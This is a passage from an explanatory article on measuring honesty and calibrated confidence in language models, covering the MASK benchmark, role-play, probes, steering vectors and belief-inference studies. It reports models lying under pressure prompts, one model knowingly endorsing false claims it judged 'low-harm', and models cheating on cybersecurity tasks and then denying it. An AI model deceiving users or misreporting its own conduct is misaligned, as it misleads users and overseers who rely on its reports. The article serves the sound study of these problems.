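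The study's best-known result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation +87.3%) but scored lower on honesty (−59.9%). However, small models often have no stable belief, which raises their honesty scores. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers removed those cases, and it vanished when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. In a forum post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

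Even the weaker correlation may be partly due to the labels. The honesty score compares a model's statement only with its belief, but each pressure prompt pushes towards an answer that is false according to the label. A model that already believes that answer can give it without lying, and less accurate models probably hold more such beliefs. Removing the "no belief" cases does not remove these.

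### Why the pressure must not contain evidence

Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim "new evidence suggests X" or present a "well-researched thesis", because these might change the model's belief or make it less certain. Where possible, they also set the prompts in years that the training data covers, because a model could reasonably suppose that things have changed after those years.

The comparison depends on this rule because it takes the belief from one conversation and the statement from another. Lying is a gap between the report and $c_1$, the credence after the prompt, but the neutral questions can only reveal something like $c_0$, the credence before it. Suppose the publicist's prompt included a news story that scientists had cloned a mammoth and sent it to San Diego. A model that believed the story would sincerely announce the mammoth. It would deny that there was one when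 asked the neutral question without the story, and the program would record a lie.

Excluding evidence may not be enough to keep the belief fixed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and the researchers could usually get it to stop only with convincing evidence or with prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests it was doing more than obeying an instruction. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. One could reply that the prompt did contain evidence, since a model has little besides its training and its instructions from which to learn who made it. Either way, a test that treated "I am Qwen"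 as a lie would be comparing the statement with an out-of-date belief.

One group of MASK examples, 27% of the private set, has no neutral questions. Their system prompts supply the facts and encourage the model to hide them. The researchers treat the supplied facts as the model's belief, which assumes that the model believes its instructions.

### Role-play and the scores of 2026

Smith and colleagues doubt that assumption. In one of these examples, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which it snapped to attention and assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie, but Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, and a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying. When the researchers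 asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer, which it seldom did for real users' prompts.

When told to stop role-playing, Gemini nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini. This is evidence against the worry that MASK's prompts change beliefs as the Qwen prompt did, but it is also evidence that Gemini was playing a part. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intent to be believed. They tried to build that intent into the scenarios but did not check for it in each reply.

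Some developers have since changed the grading. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defined lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which would exclude open fiction. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* introduced "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing. Under this grading, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90%. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier xAI coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, above the company's limit of 50%. Both the models and the grading changed between that result and the later ones, so the difference doesn't measure how much more honest the models became.

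Scores for Anthropic's models also rose. On the private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95%. On the public examples, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of the company's 2026 reports, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives only around 45% for the coding model it assesses, compared with 88.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

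The trend has also reversed at least once. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it that way. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false and went along with them partly because it judged them "low-harm". This reasoning is better evidence of a gap between statement and belief than the neutral questions alone, because it comes from the same conversation as the statement, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant anyone to believe the claims.

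### Whether the neutral answer is the belief

Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. They argue that a belief should show up in many contexts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital. They cite research in which models that had stored a fact used it across different prompts. They also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if larger models have more settled beliefs.

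The checks are good at catching guesses, because guesses tend to vary from one attempt to the next, but they can't catch a distortion that affects every neutral question in the same way. Smith and colleagues mention that models sometimes deny abilities they plainly show in other contexts, possibly because they were trained to refuse requests. Suppose a model has such an ability and believes that it does, but has learned always to deny it. It would give the same denial three times and answer the related questions to match, so the procedure would record the denial as its belief. If a pressure prompt then led the model to admit the ability, the procedure would count the true answer as a lie.

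The MASK researchers checked their verdicts mainly by asking GPT-4o about its own statements. After each reply to a pressure prompt, they added a question meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and noted whether it disowned what it had said. With evasive replies excluded, its self-reports agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o's overall results suggest that about 67% of such cases were lies, so a model that disowned every statement would have reached about 67% agreement. The self-reports are therefore informative, and they make it unlikely that most of the recorded lies came from misreading the replies or from a lasting change of belief.

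But the follow-up question is also asked without pressure, so a habit that distorts the neutral answers could distort the confession too. Models also don't always confess. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five leading models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. If such a model denied it consistently, someone using MASK's procedure would conclude that the model believed it hadn't cheated. The danger is smaller for questions about mammoths and poverty rates, where a model has no obvious reason to keep up a falsehood once the role is over.

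A stricter test would look for evidence of the belief outside the model's direct answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that lie detectors need testing on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and finds that existing models trained for this purpose often fail that requirement. Cooney et al. built 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning and carry over to tasks outside their training. Such a test would catch a model that thinks one thing and answers another, but only if the model writes its thoughts down.

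### From yes or no to a degree of belief

In MASK, a belief about a yes/no proposition is either "yes" or "no", so the benchmark misses many changes in confidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 that a claim is true, answers "yes" to every neutral question, and under pressure says the claim is certain. MASK classifies it as honest, although it has overstated its credence by 0.45. If another model has a credence of 0.95 and under pressure says only that opinions differ, it has understated its credence by about as much, and MASK classifies it as evasive.

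Scoring degrees of belief would change nearly every step. The researchers would need one number for the model's credence, taken from the neutral questions, and another for the confidence its statement expresses under pressure. A press release contains no percentage, so a second model would have to estimate one, as Botas and colleagues' judges did for the Pander Score. The difference between the two numbers would replace the verdict of "lie" or "honest", and a Brier score would replace accuracy. The researchers would also have to decide how large a difference must be to count, given that the neutral answers also vary.

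The "no belief" category would also have to change. If a model has a credence of 0.7 and says "yes" 70% of the time, the chance that three of its answers agree is $0.7^3 + 0.3^3$, or 37%. MASK would therefore usually classify it as having no belief, even though 0.7 is a definite credence. If the temperature were so low that the model always gave its most likely answer, it would pass the repetition test every time. A better consistency check for credences would use the rules of probability. For example, a model shouldn't be more confident that the San Diego Zoo has a living mammoth than that there is a living mammoth anywhere.

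A graded test would also need a stricter rule against new evidence. A weak hint that lowers a credence from 0.95 to 0.85 does little harm in the present test because the answer is still "yes". In a graded test, it would look like a distortion of 10 points unless the researchers could work out how much of the change the hint justified.

The hardest choice would be how to word the neutral question, because different wordings can produce the same "yes" with very different levels of confidence. Kim and Kang compared two prompts that put no pressure on the model to deceive, yet confidence in the same answers was far higher after one than after the other. A report made under pressure could fall between two such figures, and it would then overstate the model's confidence relative to one and understate it relative to the other.

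## Stated confidence compared with internal signals

To find out what a model believes, MASK asks it again without the pressure and uses that answer as the reference point for the one given under pressure. Researchers can also use signals that don't require the model to report its beliefs, such as token probabilities, agreement among samples, or activations. These signals often disagree with one another, though they may seem closer to a credence than anything a model says about itself. Researchers have also trained some of them to predict correct answers, so comparing stated confidence with those signals again involves correctness.

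### One set of answers, two scores

An early study of grammar, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), treated correctness and a model's own credence as separate standards. It compared two ways of testing a model's grammar, such as whether it matches plural subjects with plural verbs. A researcher can enter "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

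Hu and Levy compared prompted answers with direct probabilities in six models, using tasks that ranged from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. They measured how often the prompted answers were correct (for example, choosing "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied") and how well they correlated with the model's direct probabilities. The prompted answers were usually less accurate than the direct probabilities, and the correlation weakened as the question became less like next-word prediction.

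Hu and Levy concluded that a model can have knowledge of English that it fails to show when asked. They needed both scores for this, because a weak correlation shows only that the two methods differ. The higher accuracy of the direct probabilities suggested that the knowledge was in those probabilities.

The same reasoning is less reliable for beliefs about facts. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a prediction about text, so it is natural to read it from the model's output. But the probability of "Paris" as the next word depends on what people tend to write and how they phrase it, as well as on the model's credence in the fact.

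### Faithful calibration

Research on *faithful calibration* compares how sure a model sounds with how sure it is by some internal measure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim for this match because it depends only on the model and not on the outside world. Researchers usually estimate this *intrinsic confidence* from repeated samples, as the share that don't contradict the original claim. To measure the wording's *decisiveness*, they have another language model rate from 0 to 1 how sure it would sound to a human reader. For a response with $n$ claims, faithfulness is

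$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|$$

where $D_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $C_i$ is the intrinsic confidence in it.

Suppose a model writes that a bridge "probably opened in 1932". The judge rates the decisiveness of this wording at 0.7, and 6 of 10 further replies also give 1932. The gap is 0.1, so faithfulness is 0.9. If the model had stated the date flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, faithfulness would have been 0.6.

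A model that is nearly always sure, and always sounds sure, would get a high average score without ever adjusting its wording. Researchers therefore often average within each level of intrinsic confidence, then weight the levels equally. If the levels run evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5. A model that always sounds half sure still scores 0.75, because the gap between its stated and intrinsic confidence ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. A score of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its confidence.

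### The same mistake ten times

Suppose that all ten further replies give 1932, but the bridge opened in 1936. Intrinsic confidence is 1, so the flat statement gets a perfect score and any hedge would lower it. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. If agreement among samples measures credence, the flat statement matches the model's credence exactly, even though it expresses full confidence in a false answer.

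However, a model might be unsure and still give the same reply every time, like a student who always guesses C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. A very small model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, but its activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. If the activations reflect the model's doubt, a confident answer would be unfaithful, even though the sampling method would rate it as fully faithful. This is one illustrative question, and Liang and colleagues note that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers test measures of it against something that does, usually correctness.

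Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model got 36.5% of the questions wrong all ten times. Its wrong answers to a question could differ, so it repeated the same mistake ten times on at most 36.5% of the questions.

Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct according to an answer key. Cacioli nevertheless described these targets as coming from "the model's own sampling distribution" and not from an outside source of correct answers. If the model gave 1932 ten times and the key lists 1936, the target is 5%, whereas faithful calibration would require 100%.

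### Which signal is the intrinsic one?

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three estimates of intrinsic confidence on the same written reasoning. The first uses token probabilities. The second combines them with activations and carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. The third comes from restarting the model ten times at a given step and counting how often it continues consistently with the original. The table shows averages for two models on AIME (competition mathematics problems) and HLE (very hard expert questions).

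| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Confidence: tokens | Confidence: tokens and activations | Confidence: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.885 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.700 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy was ten times higher on AIME than on HLE, but its faithfulness was almost the same, at 0.79 on both by the token measure and 0.66 and 0.65 by the sampling measure. The confidence figures needn't match accuracy, because they are averages over reasoning steps, and a step can be right when the final answer is wrong. Still, the faithfulness score is little help in judging whether the final answer is right.

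How faithful a model's wording appears also depends on how its confidence is estimated. On HLE, QwQ-32B's average decisiveness was only 0.06 below its confidence by the token measure, which looks nearly faithful, but about 0.28 below by the measure that includes activations, which looks like serious understatement.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scales. The token measure has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw score of 5.6 becomes 0.7, which exactly matches wording with a decisiveness of 0.7. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.56 and a gap of 0.14. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on order, but they also differ between the two measures. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token measure and only 0.10 with the sampling measure. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may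 have no "single, estimator-independent uncertainty signal" to put into words.

The judge in these studies interprets hedges as a human reader would, so a model could seem unfaithful because it uses hedges in its own consistent way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets by averaging the intrinsic confidence of all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge, such as "I think". For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. So someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one kind of question would often misread them on another. The averages were less accurate on other datasets for all 13 models, though for some the difference was small.

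Training can also change the internal signals. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of their hedges and stated percentages but worsened the calibration of their token probabilities and sample agreement. If token probabilities are credences, this training made the models' beliefs less well calibrated. It is at least as plausible that the training changed how the models choose words without changing their beliefs.

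### What the forecasters' probe learned

Probes can avoid relying on either sampling or wording. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied reads a question and some news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained their probe on tens of thousands of the model's forecasts, marked as correct or incorrect. The training penalises confident errors heavily, which pushes the probe's output towards the share of similar forecasts that were correct.

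On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was close to calibrated when it stated confidence below 50%, but overconfident above that. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44%.

The probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.756, and stated confidence had 0.758. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct forecast has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

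Together, these two results suggest that the probe may have learned from the labels what scale to use. A formula fitted to labelled forecasts could do much the same without access to the model's activations, replacing every 93% with 70%, every 75% with 44%, and so on. This would greatly improve calibration but leave AUROC at exactly 0.758, because the forecasts would stay in the same order.

Nearly equal AUROCs don't prove this, since the probe and the stated numbers might each separate different forecasts well. A fairer comparison would first correct the stated confidence using the same labels as the probe. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar with mathematics problems. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

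The researchers conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but the calibration results would fit equally well if the model's credence really were 0.93 when it states 93%. On that account, the probe outputs about 0.70 for these forecasts because training on the labels led it to, and it is better calibrated than the model because its output doesn't match the model's credence.

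Better ranking would be stronger evidence, because rescaling cannot produce it. The researchers found it in GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose Chinese model, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and stated confidence had one of 0.691. The advantage remained when they removed cases in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. A similar check on the related GLM-4.7-Flash left a smaller advantage that could be due to chance. On the mathematics problems, the probe also ranked answers better than any alternative, even for the model whose corrected statements were better calibrated. The activations of at least some models therefore contain information about correctness that their stated confidence omits.

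A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not reliably separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, such a model, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

### When the evidence changes

Sarfati and colleagues offer a second kind of support that doesn't rest on calibration. They removed one news article from the prompt, or inserted a misleading one, and measured how far the probe's output and the model's stated probability shifted. Across 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions matched 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the stated probability but left the written reasoning essentially the same, and the directions still matched in 79% of these.

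This is good evidence that the probe responds to something connected with the forecast, and the probe could help an auditor find articles whose influence the written reasoning doesn't mention. It is weaker evidence that the model has a confidence it doesn't state, because the probe tracked the stated probability. In these cases the model's output included the change in probability but not the reason for it. A probe that detected the number the model was about to state, and rescaled it, would also have tracked the stated probability.

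Another result suggests that the probes may not measure confidence in a particular answer. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe gives the same output for every forecast on a question. If the model names different stadiums in two attempts, the probe might give 0.8 both times, but it would be inconsistent to have a credence of 0.8 in each stadium. The output is easier to understand as an estimate of how often the model gets questions like this right.

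The model may not always have settled on an answer by the end of the prompt. When a larger model from the same family had to answer without reasoning, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of questions. On the other third, reasoning usually led to a different answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the accuracy signal and the stated confidence in the same model. They used three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For accuracy, they asked a model only to solve each problem, 50 times over, and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. For stated confidence, they asked the model only to rate its chances from 0 to 100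 and trained another probe to predict the rating.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. For these two probes it was below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers also removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a probe could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before. They conclude that the models contain the information needed to state calibrated confidence but do not use it when they state their confidence.

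The separation is convincing evidence that these models' ratings don't depend much on the signal that predicts accuracy. But if a model's ratings are barely related to its accuracy, probes for the two will almost inevitably find different directions, so the separation partly reflects how poor the ratings are. It also doesn't show which direction, if either, represents what the model believes. The model could have an accurate belief about its chances but not report it. Or the rating could reflect a mistaken belief, while the accuracy direction reflects features of the problem that make errors likely.

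The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar found the directions by a different method. They subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its chances of solving the problem, the cosine similarity between the directions rose to +0.26 in a later layer. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

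The researchers call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for confidence. However, their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the written solution can't have caused the reversal. Preparing to write one might have. Either way, a researcher who used only one of the prompts would be misled about how the model's confidence relates to its ability.

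### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar then changed the models' stated confidence directly. They collected activations under eleven versions of the rating prompt, most of which told the model how confident to be (for example, "Assign confidence below 20 for most problems"). They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a *steering vector*, which they added to the activations while the model was writing its rating. On mathematics problems, this could lower Mistral 7B's average rating from 65% to 23% or raise it to 99%, depending on the vector's strength and sign.

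To improve calibration, the researchers chose a separate strength for each question. The accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success, and a formula fitted to questions with known success rates corrected the estimate. They then picked the strength that would, on average, produce the corrected estimate. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

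These are large improvements, and users would benefit from them. But the method would work equally well with targets from any other source, such as a separate program that estimated each success rate from the text of the question. The experiment shows that steering can control the confidence the model states and that the targets were accurate, but it can't show that the model believed them, particularly as the steering vector came largely from instructions about what confidence to state.

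### A belief or a clue

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct might detect the model's beliefs about those answers, or it might detect signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar name or a long calculation. In the second case, the probe would have learned from its training labels how those signs relate to the chance of success, and the model itself might hold no belief about that chance. Similarly, a chess coach with a heart-rate monitor might learn to predict a player's blunders better than the player can, but it wouldn't follow that the player believed the moves were bad.

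The usual controls don't separate these possibilities. When Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on random labels, the probes did no better than chance, so the probes trained on real labels had found a real pattern. But that pattern could still be the difficulty of the questions. A better control would be to train a probe to predict the first model's errors from a second model's activations on the same questions. If this probe did about as well as one trained on the first model's activations, the signal would mostly be about the questions. If it did much worse, the signal would be specific to the first model, as a belief about its own answers should be. Yona and colleagues mention comparisons between models as one way to check whether a model's hedging reflects its internal state or only a learned tendency to hedge about rare names.

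Even a signal specific to one model could be information that the model never uses. A belief should affect what the model does, such as whether it looks something up or changes its answer. Researchers could test for such effects by changing the accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy direction to choose their targets but steered only along the direction for stated confidence, so their experiments don't show whether the accuracy direction affects what the model does.

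## Inferring one belief from many answers and decisions

A belief should affect decisions as well as stated confidence, so researchers can ask a model many different questions about the same case and check whether one degree of belief accounts for all the answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treated each answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden state, so they did not rely on any single prompt to show the belief.

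### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a survey would produce the higher average response.

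Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a phrase or a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under one of three kinds of rule, each set at four levels of strictness. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. All three rules imply a cut-off of 20% for someone who maximises the average payoff.

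The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gives each case a hidden state $z$ between 0 and 1. It assumes that all 16 answers depend on $z$ and are otherwise independent. For a yes/no decision $j$, the log-odds of "yes" are

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z)$ is the log-odds of $z$. The fit chooses $\alpha_j$ and a positive $\beta_j$ for each prompt, so a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. The point at which both choices are equally likely is the fitted threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and $\beta_j = 2$, the language model says "yes" 16% of the time when $z$ is 0.1 and 75% of the time when $z$ is 0.3.

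The fit uses only the model's answers, not correctness labels, so a model with badly mistaken beliefs could fit as well as an accurate one.

### Predicting some answers from others

To test the fit, Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases. They estimated $z$ in these cases from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Smolin and Wilder summarise this as AUCs above 0.90. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

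A model could also answer consistently without a degree of belief, for example by giving each patient a rough severity score and using it for every question. A harder test makes this less likely for the most capable models. The researchers fitted the relation between state and decision on two kinds of rule and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. AUROC stayed close to 1 for these models. A severity score for kidney patients has no obvious connection to a 20% cut-off in Werewolf, whereas a probability means the same thing in both. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve predictions.

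The researchers also used the fit to evaluate a single prompt. They estimated $z$ from the numerical report alone, predicted the other 15 answers, and compared the result with predictions that used every answer except the target. For the best models, the numerical report retained over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected by chance. For weak models, it retained much less.

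A good summary of a belief should also contain all the information the model used in its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease and orders tests for half of them. If the tested patients turn out to be sick more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its 30% estimate left out. Yamin and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the reported probability is the true belief of a roughly rational agent, whatever the agent's preferences. In four medical settings, they found that models' decisions did contain such extra information, though only a little for the strongest models. Some of this extra information may have arisen because they asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, where the model could reason differently.

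Running that test requires knowing who was sick, but the reports don't have to be accurate. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of it on their inferred states, the only step where they used correct outcomes. For the most capable models, the average remaining association between decision and outcome was less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency.

### What sets the scale

The fit shows that the best models' answers vary together from case to case, but not which number on the scale is the model's credence. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the numerical report equals $z$ on average. Without such an assumption, the decisions would fit equally well on many scales.

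Two hypothetical models are told to act at 20%. The first follows the instruction exactly, but its numerical reports double the odds of its credence, so it reports a credence of 0.2 as 0.33. The second reports its credence accurately but doesn't act until that credence reaches 0.33. Both models' reports average 0.33 at the point where they switch from "no" to "yes", so the fit gives both a threshold of 0.33, even though only the first model's reports are biased relative to its credence.

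For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so its reports and decisions used the same scale. This is evidence against a distortion that affects only the numerical report, but it can't rule out one that affects every answer. All 16 prompts asked the model to reason first. A model that writes "about 25%" in its reasoning could report that figure and also compare it with a 20% cut-off to make its decision. Its answers would then agree even if its credence were really 15%.

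Weaker models' thresholds were often far from the instructed ones and varied with the kind of rule. These models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

The method could help separate a change in credence from a change in reporting. A researcher could add a user's opinion to the numerical question only, and see whether the report moves away from the state inferred from the other 15 answers. If the researcher then added the opinion to all 16 prompts and the decisions also shifted, the opinion would have affected something they share with the report. Smolin and Wilder didn't run this experiment, but they found that the shared state can change within a single case. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several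 times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different reports without either being a misreport.

### Bets against the stated forecast

In an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three settings.

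In one experiment, models gave forecasts on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet on the same questions at stated market odds. If a model's forecast is 60% and the market's is 45%, it should bet on "yes". Each model bet on the side implied by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet against their forecasts more often than not. All but one model bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so most could do the task in principle.

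In the second setting, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. Pal and colleagues checked only whether models searched more often when less confident, without assuming a correct level of confidence for searching. They used a rank correlation, in which 1 means perfect consistency. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and a few were near zero.

In the third, a user told the model its answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The average correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same behaviour looked unrelated to confidence when the researchers measured confidence by token probability (0.04), but fairly consistent with it when they used agreement among samples (0.59).

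Pal and colleagues also report that better calibration didn't reliably bring more consistent behaviour. Across models, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17. This supports keeping the two standards separate, although seven models are few for such a comparison. Their ranking of confidence measures is less informative because it compares results from different tests. Sampling had the highest average consistency, at 0.61, and stated confidence the lowest, at 0.36. But the sampling figure comes only from three open models in the user-challenge test, where the researchers didn't use stated confidence.

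### Why the studies disagree

The two studies have no models in common, and differences in capability probably explain part of the gap. Smolin and Wilder also found weak models inconsistent, and their strongest models are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. But capability can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models in the same study.

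The definitions of consistency also differ. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability for an event but refuses a bet on it that would be profitable on average at any probability above 20%. Pal and colleagues would count this as a contradiction. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would fit a higher threshold to the model's decisions, and could then predict its refusals. This leniency matters less for the strongest models, whose fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

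The betting task has problems of its own. The betting prompt included the market's probability, while the published example of a forecasting prompt didn't. The price is evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its forecast on seeing it. Revision towards the price would make the best bet smaller, but wouldn't change its direction. A model at 60% that sees a market at 45% and settles on 50% should still bet on "yes". Bets on the wrong side need another explanation, and there are several candidates:

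- When the researchers measured confidence by token probability, they asked for a one-letter answer without reasoning, but they let the model reason before betting. As Sarfati and colleagues found, reasoning often changes a forecast.
- The published betting prompt contains one worked example, which recommends a bet on "yes". A model that copied it would bet on "yes" whatever its forecast.
- When the forecast is close to the market price, a small random difference between conversations is enough to reverse the bet.

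Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measures may be at fault, but consider it equally plausible that models have no fixed internal confidence guiding their actions. Running the betting task on newer models, with both prompts including the market price and allowing room for reasoning, would help decide between these explanations.

### Predictable choices, unreliable reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a different gap, between the attribute a model says matters most and the one that most influences its choice. They had models choose between two invented options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then estimated from past choices how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices,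 but the attribute the model named was the most influential one, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time.

Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. To test whether the weights or the model's own account was better when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

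This result doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's. In both studies, a simple formula predicted models' choices well. Freedman and Toni tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices. A model could do that poorly and still report its degree of belief accurately as a number. Freedman and Toni's weights also describe a model's priorities more than its degrees of belief.

### Changing the confidence signal

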